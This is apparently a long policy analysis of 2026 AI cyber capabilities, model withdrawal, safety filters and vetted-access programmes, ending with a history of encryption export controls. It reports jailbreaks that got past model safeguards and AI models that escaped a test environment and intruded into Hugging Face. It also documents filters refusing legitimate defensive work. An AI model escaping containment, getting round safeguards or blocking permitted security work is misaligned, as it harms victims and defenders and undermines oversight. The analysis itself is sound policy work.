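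A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability. GLM-5.2 matched models from just before the jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jump. The next open model, K2.7's successor Kimi K3, hadn't made it by July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never ran its own code in the browser, the final stage of an exploit, with any of the 41 Chrome flaws. The best American models did so with an average of 20. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already take over a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a way in.

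Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may be one reason for the shorter lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may also explain why Kimi K3 does so badly at exploits. A developer can copy only the answers that the stronger model gives, and the American companies' filters block requests to build exploits, so the copy may therefore inherit more of the stronger model's ordinary coding skill than of its hacking skill.

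If so, withdrawing a model might slow the open models down a little by removing a source of answers. It can't have made much difference in June, because GLM-5.2 came out a week after Fable 5, too soon for its developers to have learned much from that model, and the older models that a rival could learn from stayed on sale.

### The gap in late 2026

In August Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios reported the announcement on 14 August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the planned release was about 28 August. The extra work seems to have achieved little, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of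 advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Other testers rate it somewhat lower. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates it equal to the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is about February, two months before Mythos Preview. These findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

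Free AI models can turn published security fixes into attacks often enough to be dangerous. Mozilla publishes the code of some security fixes before the new version of Firefox reaches users, and until then anyone can study the fix and attack the old version. In June, doing this quickly required a restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview needed hours for what used to take weeks. By October, a free model could do it too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page could let the attacker read any file on the user's computer. The work used about $1,000 worth of computing.

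The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Withdrawing one of these models today would therefore still deprive attackers of a capability that no open model offers. But they would need that capability only against well-defended targets, and most of the flaws in a backlog like Glasswing's are in ordinary open-source projects.

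### What attackers actually did

Attackers were using AI well before June. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three milestones. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely. In July 2026, in the Hugging Face incident, an AI model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. In mid-August suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to governments and has reason to stress the danger, and the model in the July incident was not a criminal's tool. Still, the 2025 campaign shows that capable attackers didn't need Fable 5, since it took place months before that model existed.

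It is harder to know whether attackers tried to exploit the flaws that Anthropic's models had found. By late September, attackers had used 2 of the 300 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic or Glasswing in real attacks, according to The Hacker News. One was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a program for sharing files. Of the 300 flaws, 180 were critical or high in severity. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 flaws, but still only two used in attacks, so the rate fell from 0.67% to 0.45%.

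Two cases are too few for a precise rate. Even if the 300 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 2.4%. They aren't a random sample, because VulnCheck can count only public flaws, which leaves out those that Glasswing's partners patched quietly. It also can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers with secret flaws try to avoid notice.

Even so, the low rate weakens the critics' case and the government's about equally. In the earlier example with a thousand flaws, attackers found about 9% of them before defenders did. If attackers use only a small share of those, the number of real attacks that a withdrawal causes or prevents is much smaller than the number of flaws for which it changes who finds them first.

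Public exploit code is an even worse guide to what attackers are doing. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Much of the growth comes from AI-written entries. Fake exploits for well-known flaws have become common, and VulnCheck's usual reason for rejecting an entry is that it contains no exploit code.

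In late October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting system GitLab, became known as Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the point when AI's security risks started to materialise. But Lambert also sees reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs. Black October was mainly a wave of disclosures, which a successful defence would also produce.

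### Why defenders might switch more slowly

Defenders could also have switched models, and by CAISI's scores they had better substitutes than attackers did. GPT-5.5 scored 97% as high as Mythos Preview at rewriting programs but only 71% as high at building exploits. Opus 4.8 scored 76% and 67% as high, and GLM-5.2 scored 52% and 37%. Rewriting a program is much closer to a maintainer's work than hijacking a browser is, though it isn't the same as patching. A withdrawal hurts defenders more than attackers when attackers keep a larger share of their speed. Judging by these scores, defenders would probably have kept the larger share, at least compared with attackers who need exploits.

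This is the strongest objection to the critics' claim. Their best answer is that a score doesn't include the time it takes to switch. Nobody seems to have measured how long switching took in June, but it is fairly clear what that time would be spent on.

The bank in Ohio that had built Fable 5 into its code review can switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening if it already buys Claude from Anthropic, because the contract and data terms presumably cover both. GPT-5.5 would be a better substitute on most of CAISI's scores, but if the bank has no contract with OpenAI, its lawyers have to negotiate one and its security staff have to approve sending source code to a new company. Data terms alone can stop a purchase, as when Microsoft dropped Fable 5 from an internal tool over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. A public agency might also have to go through procurement, which could easily take longer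 than the shutdown did.

The bank then has to check that its system still works. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, raise more false alarms, or write patches that fail in new ways. A careful team would first test the model on a few dozen flaws that the team has already repaired and compare the results before trusting it with new ones. The new model may also refuse to write a working exploit that a defender wants for testing a patch. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their outer safeguards off, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. OpenAI runs a programme for defenders called Daybreak, but a team that hadn't joined by 12 June would have had to apply during the disruption.

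An open-weight model avoids several of these problems. The bank's code never leaves its own computers, and, as AISI points out, no provider can change the model or discontinue it. A team that had Kimi K2.7 running as a backup on 12 June had a tool that no American order could switch off. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, security testing and enforcing its own rules of use as such a team's responsibilities. The best open models were also Chinese. Attackers have no policy against using Chinese software, but a bank or a defence contractor may not allow it near its code at all.

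A withdrawal can hurt defenders more than attackers if defenders take too long to switch models. Suppose a withdrawal lasts 18 days, and defenders work at half speed while they switch and at 95% afterwards. If attackers keep 80% of their speed, the two sides lose about the same when the switch takes six days. If attackers keep 90%, the losses are equal when it takes two days. These percentages are invented, but they show how little time defenders have to switch. Mozilla, which found it trivial to swap models, would come out about even or slightly ahead. The bank would be worse off unless Opus 4.8 was good enough.

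Defenders as a whole don't seem to have stopped finding flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Organisations usually publish a flaw some time after finding it, so many of these were probably found in April and May. Even so, the June count makes a general collapse in defenders' work unlikely.

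### What slows attackers down

Attackers also face difficulties when they switch models, and these can be serious with hosted models. An attacker who relies on GPT-5.5 has to disguise each task and may lose the account halfway through. The scores CAISI measured without safeguards are therefore an upper limit on what attackers get from hosted models.

Open models remove most of this friction. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build exploits step by step for ten of the Chrome flaws. An attacker who runs it privately can also remove its remaining refusals. Money isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimates that a long run against the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it matched. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model, it cost $1.19. Attackers would have to set up servers,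 but they can rent the hardware.

Skill used to be the main barrier to finding software flaws, but for simple flaws that barrier has nearly gone. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, using two free AI models, took six hours to find a real flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. A criminal could find flaws the same way and not report them.

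Breaking in is only part of a criminal's business. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an underground economy of people who sell access, move money and trade in tools, and argues that no single task limits most of it. Saxe considers a private AI agent dangerous because it helps with many of these tasks at once. If that is right, removing the best model for one task, such as building exploits, would slow most criminals only slightly, because they could get most of the benefit from a mediocre model that nobody can monitor. A withdrawal would mainly slow attackers who use new flaws against hard targets, and many of those attackers work for governments that can build their own tools.

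### How long the gap has to last

Withdrawing a model helps only if attackers lack an equivalent tool for long enough that defenders can finish some repairs. In the example with a thousand flaws, defenders repair 2% of the remaining flaws each day. Stopping attackers completely for five days would reduce the number of flaws that attackers reach first by about a tenth. Halving that number would take the 35-day head start calculated earlier. Days when defenders are also stopped don't count toward the head start, because neither side gains on the other.

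If a free open-weight equivalent arrives five months after a closed model, restricting the closed model can gain about five months at most. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. A team that repairs 2% of its backlog a day would clear 95% of it in five months. The open-source maintainers in Anthropic's count patched about three flaws a day between May and November, while roughly 3,000 were open on average, a rate of about 0.1% a day. At that pace they would clear about 15% in five months, so a longer lag would help them less than having more maintainers would.

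For a single flaw, the gap also has to cover the time users take to install the patch. If a serious flaw was reported on 12 June, the patch took two weeks (the average Anthropic gave), and installation took the 30 days that Project Zero then allowed, most users would be safe by 26 July, or by 2 August if the team lost a week switching models. The order ended on 30 June. If it had stayed in force, it could have protected such repairs until about 28 August, when GLM-5.3 was due, provided defenders had kept a model good enough to finish them.

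## The return of the models with stricter filters and vetted access

Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 with a stricter filter than it had in June. Customers could use the model again, but not for everything they had before, so its return was also a partial withdrawal. Like a shutdown, a stricter filter hurts defenders more than attackers when attackers keep a larger share of their speed. Unlike the shutdown, the new filter had no end date, but nobody had to look for a substitute because Anthropic supplied one automatically.

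### How the filter decides what to block

Anthropic classes requests to Fable 5 as benign, ambiguous or harmful, and its safeguard classifier blocks the ambiguous and harmful ones. In the photo library example, a maintainer's request to add support for a new picture format is benign. A request to search the library for security flaws is ambiguous, because a maintainer and an attacker would word it the same way. A request for a chain of exploits that takes over a phone is harmful.

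The classifier also blocks benign requests that look a little like ambiguous ones, and these make up the safety margin. A maintainer's question about why the library crashes on a certain picture might fall into it, since the answer could describe a vulnerability. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users.

The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, so fewer harmful requests get through. It also makes a jailbreak less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the borderline tasks in the margin and has to get much further to obtain an exploit chain. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon reported in June reached only one of these borderline tasks.

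A filter with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests because almost everyone who uses a coding model is harmless. Suppose a filter checks a million requests a day, and 100 of them come from attackers. At one setting, it blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. At a stricter setting, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 3% of the harmless ones, or about 30,000. The stricter setting therefore stops nine more dangerous requests but also blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones.

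The customer gets a notice when Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked request. The switch may hardly matter for a short question, but a long repair takes many requests, so a single block can pass part of the job to the weaker model. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the filter would block some benign requests at first and that the company was already working on improvements, but the next version blocked more benign requests.

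### What the July filter cost

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it does not measure how well the filter stops other techniques. Blocking that technique also barely hindered attackers, since other models could produce the same results.

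The drawback for ordinary users, whose harmless requests the new classifier flags more often, is better documented. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions on two of the company's tests, one covering software work and the other professional services tasks. The scores are the percentage of tasks the model completed on its first attempt.

| Test | June version | July version |
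|---|---|---|
| Software: debugging from telemetry | 69.67 | 50.33 |
| Software: integration | 61.33 | 59.33 |
| Software: average of the two | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Professional services | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Almost the whole loss is in debugging from telemetry, which is the logs, error messages and measurements that running software produces. Integration (building code that connects systems) hardly changed, and neither did the professional-services tasks.

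Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which would have had to interfere very often to cause it. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the whole software test. If it does about as well on the debugging half, and the tasks it received were typical, the classifier must have passed it about four in five tasks. Even if Opus 4.8 had failed every task it received, the classifier would have had to pass it more than a quarter of the tasks.

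It makes sense that the loss fell on debugging, because debugging from telemetry and repairing a vulnerability both involve working back from a symptom to the mistake that caused it. If the photo library crashes on a user's phone, the crash report shows that the program wrote outside its memory, and the maintainer has to trace this to the faulty multiplication. An attacker with the same report would do the same, so a filter has little basis for telling them apart. A programmer who adds a feature starts from a description of what the code should do, which looks much less suspicious.

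If repair speed fell in proportion to these scores, defenders who relied on Fable 5 kept about 72% of their speed at diagnosis and 97% at writing new code. Most attackers lost almost no speed, because the June filter was already sending their dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. On these figures, the July filter fits the critics' claim better than the shutdown does.

The July filter may have hurt defenders more in total than the shutdown did. By Mercor's scores, the shutdown moved Fable 5's users from 65.5% down to Opus 4.8's 45.3%, a loss of about 20 points for 18 days. The filter lowered their score by about 11 points, and Anthropic loosened it around the beginning of September with the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. If the filter stayed as Mercor found it until then, that loss lasted about two months, and multiplying points by days gives a total nearly twice the shutdown's. But a customer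 who noticed the problem could have moved the debugging to another company's model and would then have lost less.

Mercor's test covers ordinary software work, so it doesn't measure how well either version finds vulnerabilities, confirms them or checks that a patch fixes them. The loss on security repairs might be smaller than 19 points, because Fable 5 had already refused a lot of security work in June, leaving less for a stricter filter to block. It might also be larger, because code and crash reports from a security repair look more suspicious than those from a slow website.

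The test also leaves out the benefit of a wide margin, which is meant to protect against bypasses that nobody has found yet. A bypass that unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities would have given attackers something no open model offered. Anthropic knew of no such bypass when it brought Fable 5 back. Nobody can count the attacks that the extra margin prevented, but Amazon's technique being harmless doesn't mean there were none.

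### Complaints from people with permission

Filters were hindering legitimate security work before Fable 5 existed. In April, the security researcher Helton (2026) described one case in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help spot interesting patterns in new settings in git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. The settings control scripts that git runs automatically. The filter blocked the request.

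By July such complaints were common among penetration testers. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) describes models that answer a request in full one day and refuse it the next, even for researchers the companies have vetted. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stops working as soon as it recognises a security task.

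Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained why defenders need to test whether the flaw behind a crash can be exploited. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and it is hard to confirm the danger without trying to exploit it. Mozilla skips this step by assuming the worst about each crash and fixing it. A firm that has to persuade a client to pay for an urgent repair can't do that so easily.

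Some of the people Antipov quotes aren't ordinary defenders, and some weren't badly affected. Crowdfense, which trades in exploits, prefers to look for flaws with local models because an unpublished flaw can be worth millions and its staff don't want to send it to an outside service. Better filters wouldn't change that preference. Other researchers use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and are little hindered by the filters. But Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. If he is right, the American companies also lose sight of what those specialists are doing.

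Katie Moussouris had predicted that any fix for Amazon's technique would slow defenders down, and after the models returned she wrote on Luta Security's site that it had. "Routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense," she argued, so a filter that interrupts it is more than a minor nuisance. She pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had once called a prototype filter impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. She also worries that other American companies will make their filters just as sensitive so that the government doesn't single them out next. She wants to remove only the filters most likely to hinder defenders.

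When Anthropic announced the return, it said it accepted the false alarms in order to make the rest of the model's abilities widely available, and it promised to refine the classifier. That compromise is reasonable for a customer who writes accounting software, but it does little for a maintainer who needs the abilities that the filter removes.

Anthropic later moved towards Moussouris's position. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 could help identify vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic still expected to send some tasks to its Opus models, including building exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs, for which the user may not have the source code. This division is close to the one between an image that crashes a program and a finished exploit, and it lets most maintainers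 work. Anthropic loosened the filter again in November with Fable 5.2.

Even so, in October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the public models as having "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". The company offers more access to people who need it after checking who they are.

### What happened at Hugging Face

An intrusion in July shows how a filter can hinder defenders in an emergency. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models left more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company's staff had to work out quickly which passwords and keys the models had touched and which of their actions had done damage.

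Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first gave this job to leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. The company didn't name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

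Filtered models refused to help the victim of an attack, while the intruding models, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, had far fewer restrictions. However, the July classifier may not have caused these refusals, because Opus also refused and Fable 5 had been refusing security work since its release.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, ran it on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The refusals delayed the investigation but didn't stop it. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

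Few defenders could have switched as easily as Hugging Face, which works with open models every day and has the hardware to run them. A small hospital with two computer technicians would probably have had to find and rent suitable machines in the middle of the attack, or read the logs by hand.

Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, slightly overstated the problem when she said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading AI company offered a verified way for legitimate responders to get round the filters. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program that reduced the filters for approved professionals, although in July it covered the Opus and Sonnet models and not Fable 5. Approval could be quick, and AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

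A team that hasn't applied for vetted access before an attack still has to fill in a form during it. Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the training institute SANS and co-author of a study of the incident, argues that the fallback should be a model the team has already tested, not an exception process.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged the verification programme with Project Glasswing and opened its Mythos models to far more people. Approved users now get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that depend on their tier. The table is based on the rules in force at the start of December, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

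| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised break-in tests and building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Also tests of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

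Glasswing's existing members move to Specialized Access. Applicants for the lower tiers can be much smaller. Those who can get Defense Access include regional hospitals, town utilities, small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers who have reported flaws before, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Anthropic tested the tiers with 50 trials of multi-stage attacks using Claude Opus 5.5. Without vetted access, the filter blocked every trial at the first request. It blocked 46 trials with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 trials, the same number as with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News.

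The 46 blocked trials were attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to allow. The result shows that an impostor with a Defense account would get little help with an attack. The estimate is rough, because four of the 50 trials got past the filter, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. A maintainer would want to know how often each tier blocks legitimate repairs, which these trials didn't measure. Anthropic warns that even approved users will have some permitted work refused.

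Red Team Access needs strict checks because the filter stopped none of the attacks. Anyone who steals a Red Team Access account gets roughly the model's full strength for this kind of attack, although Todd notes that Anthropic still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic therefore requires background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. It also records what most approved users do, so that it can look for misuse.

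Approval can also come too late for an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted four days. A company that applied for Defense Access at the start of a similar attack would get it about halfway through, if Anthropic met its two-day target. If the company buys Claude through a cloud provider, it would get the Mythos models about five business days after approval. Most organisations then have to switch on access for the right staff.

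### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's models also refuse fewer requests from people the company has vetted. Antipov reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme considers an applicant's identity, organisation, type of work and account security. The company has a narrower programme, Daybreak Red, for its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the users.

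O'Shei considers this a practical way to give large companies a head start, but objects that the independent maintainers whose code they rely on will get bug reports without access to the model. This is an opinion on a personal blog, and it gives no figures on who has applied or been turned away. Still, the imbalance it describes would be a problem. If GPT-6 Cyber finds ten flaws in the photo library, the library's maintainers have to check ten reports and patches with a weaker model than the one that wrote them.

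Google's Fairwind Program serves defenders that Google calls high-priority, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. In September it had more than 650 partners around the world. Google gave them Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and later they were the first to get its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

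Google took a different approach with Flash Cyber, whose developers told The Hacker News that they had put fixing vulnerabilities ahead of offensive abilities such as exploitation. If a model is much better at repair than at attack, a company can offer it more widely, and a government has less reason to withdraw it. But a model that can find a flaw and test a patch still gives an attacker a good start, so Google restricts access to Flash Cyber too.

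### Who is still left out

Moussouris had expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. On paper, the October rules are more open than she expected, since even a single maintainer can now apply. Individual applicants need a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Mythos also costs extra on the cheapest paid plan. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym or give their code away in their spare time may find these requirements too demanding.

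Some of them can get free help. Maintainers can apply to the Claude for Open Source programme, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source projects or automate that work. Anthropic also sends engineers to some operators of critical infrastructure. The credits pay for the model but not for maintainers' time, so they help most where someone is already available to review the patches.

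A small business that can't repair its own systems usually hires a specialist. The specialist's approval to use the model doesn't cover work for clients, so the firm must submit a second application for each service it offers, with a target turnaround of about a week. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let the firm's customers instruct the model directly. These rules make it harder for a criminal to hide behind a legitimate firm, but they slow down the people most likely to help a dentist's office or a village water company.

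Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so American officials help decide whether a foreign power company gets access to test its own grid. In June, Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing to more organisations in the United States and overseas. Four months later, it was still working with the government to make more of them eligible.

The lower tiers don't require this joint review, but location can still count against an applicant. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists a country's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, along with the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or police forces. Each of these grounds is sensible, but together they could exclude an honest hospital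 supplier in a country with an intrusive government, even though patients there are no less exposed to attack.

Stricter filters and vetted access give a few AI companies considerable power over the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that firms once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A security firm that gets Red Team Access in October can take clients from one still waiting for it in December.

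Anthropic may also narrow or end a vetted user's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company that exceeds its user limit on the Console, Anthropic's service for developers, loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit, so a red team could halt its own work by adding one tester too many. Each of the company's administrators counts as a user. Anthropic has handled another change more gently, giving ten weeks' notice that from 15 December Defense Access will no longer accept the long-lived keys that many automated tools use to log in.

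## Export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Vetted access gives the stronger tool to people who pass a check. The United States restricted encryption more crudely in the 1990s, letting Americans buy strong versions while most foreigners got weaker ones. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it is as dual-use as a model that finds software flaws. Diffie and Landau (2002) point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message.

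### Weaker encryption for export

The strength of good encryption depends on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed that products with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick export approval. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years.

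US export controls on encryption weakened security at home. Big companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often made a separate version for foreign customers, with "export-grade" encryption or none at all, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) by New America, a US think tank. Many other companies couldn't afford two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans too. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home would have made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

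The government wanted to keep foreign messages readable, and for a long time the controls worked. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concede that export controls held back the spread of encryption for forty of their fifty years. By the late 1990s the controls were failing. A 1999 study from George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and found their products about as good as American ones on average. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals and terrorists could get the strongest encryption while law-abiding people had only the weak encryption in ordinary products. Critics of the June 2026 order made the same argument about substitutes.

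In 1996, an expert panel set up at Congress's request advised looser export controls on encryption. Its members included many former officials, and 13 of the 16 had security clearances, so the government couldn't easily dismiss them as outsiders who hadn't seen the secret evidence. In January 2000, the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length.

### FREAK and Logjam

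When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of the ciphers it can use, and the server picks one. The standard for these connections included weak, export-grade ciphers to comply with the American rules, and many servers kept accepting them after the rules ended so that old software could still connect. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never listed those ciphers.

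On 3 March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between the user and the website, for instance by running the wireless network in a café, and changes the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The server accepts the request and sends back a weak key. Browsers should reject this key, but bugs in Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome made them accept it. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or alter the traffic.

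Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see how many servers were at risk. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of the servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted the weak encryption. A week later, 6.5% did. Among the million most popular websites, though, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The sites still accepting it included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

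Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a second attack, Logjam, on 20 May. It also made the server use a weak key, but the flaw was in the standard itself, so fixing the browser's bugs wouldn't have stopped it. The server's signed reply didn't include the type of cipher it had chosen, so the browser couldn't detect that anyone had tampered with its request. Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

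Breaking one of these keys from scratch would normally take too long to be useful during a live connection. But most of the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit prime numbers, and an attacker has to do the hard part of the calculation only once for each prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019), by the same researchers, reports that this step took them a week per prime, after which they could break any single connection in about 70 seconds. The designers had meant keys of this size to be breakable only by the NSA, but two decades later academics could break them with spare computer time.

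These percentages count servers that were open to attack, whether or not criminals attacked them. Owners fixed most of the servers fairly quickly. By August 2016, only 2% of trusted servers were still vulnerable to FREAK and 1% to Logjam, although 16% were open to DROWN, a third attack that relied on export-grade ciphers, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). Still, the people at risk in 2015 were mostly ordinary users of American and European websites, and the intelligence advantage that had justified the weak ciphers had long since disappeared.

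### A rule aimed at spyware

On the day the researchers announced Logjam, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft rule on exports of a different kind of security tool. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Each country then writes and enforces its own rules.

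The members had added "intrusion software" to their list in 2013 because the Arab Spring had shown that repressive governments were using Western spyware to read dissidents' email and watch them through their webcams, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Britain and France negotiated the new controls. The British proposal was aimed at malicious software that governments use to take over a device and copy its data, according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. One intended target was FinFisher, whose maker marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through weaknesses in software updates, the legal forum Just Security reports.

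The drafters needed a definition of intrusion software that would not also cover much of the security industry, so they set two tests. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

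The export controls did not cover intrusion software itself, so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code. Companies did need a licence to export systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. For example, a company that sold police a console for running spyware on hundreds of phones would need a licence to export the console.

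The word "technology" caused the trouble, because in export law it includes technical information. In the photo library example, a picture that only crashes the program probably isn't intrusion software, since it doesn't extract data or run code. A picture that gets past the computer's protections and runs the attacker's code is intrusion software, but a researcher in Boston could send it to a maintainer in Berlin without a licence. If the researcher also explained how to turn the crash into that exploit, the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software and need a licence, even though it would help the maintainer fix the flaw.

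Security researchers Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) objected early that the definitions put security research and defense at risk. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye later complained that the definition also covered legitimate products, because some protective software works by hooking into other programs and changing how they run.

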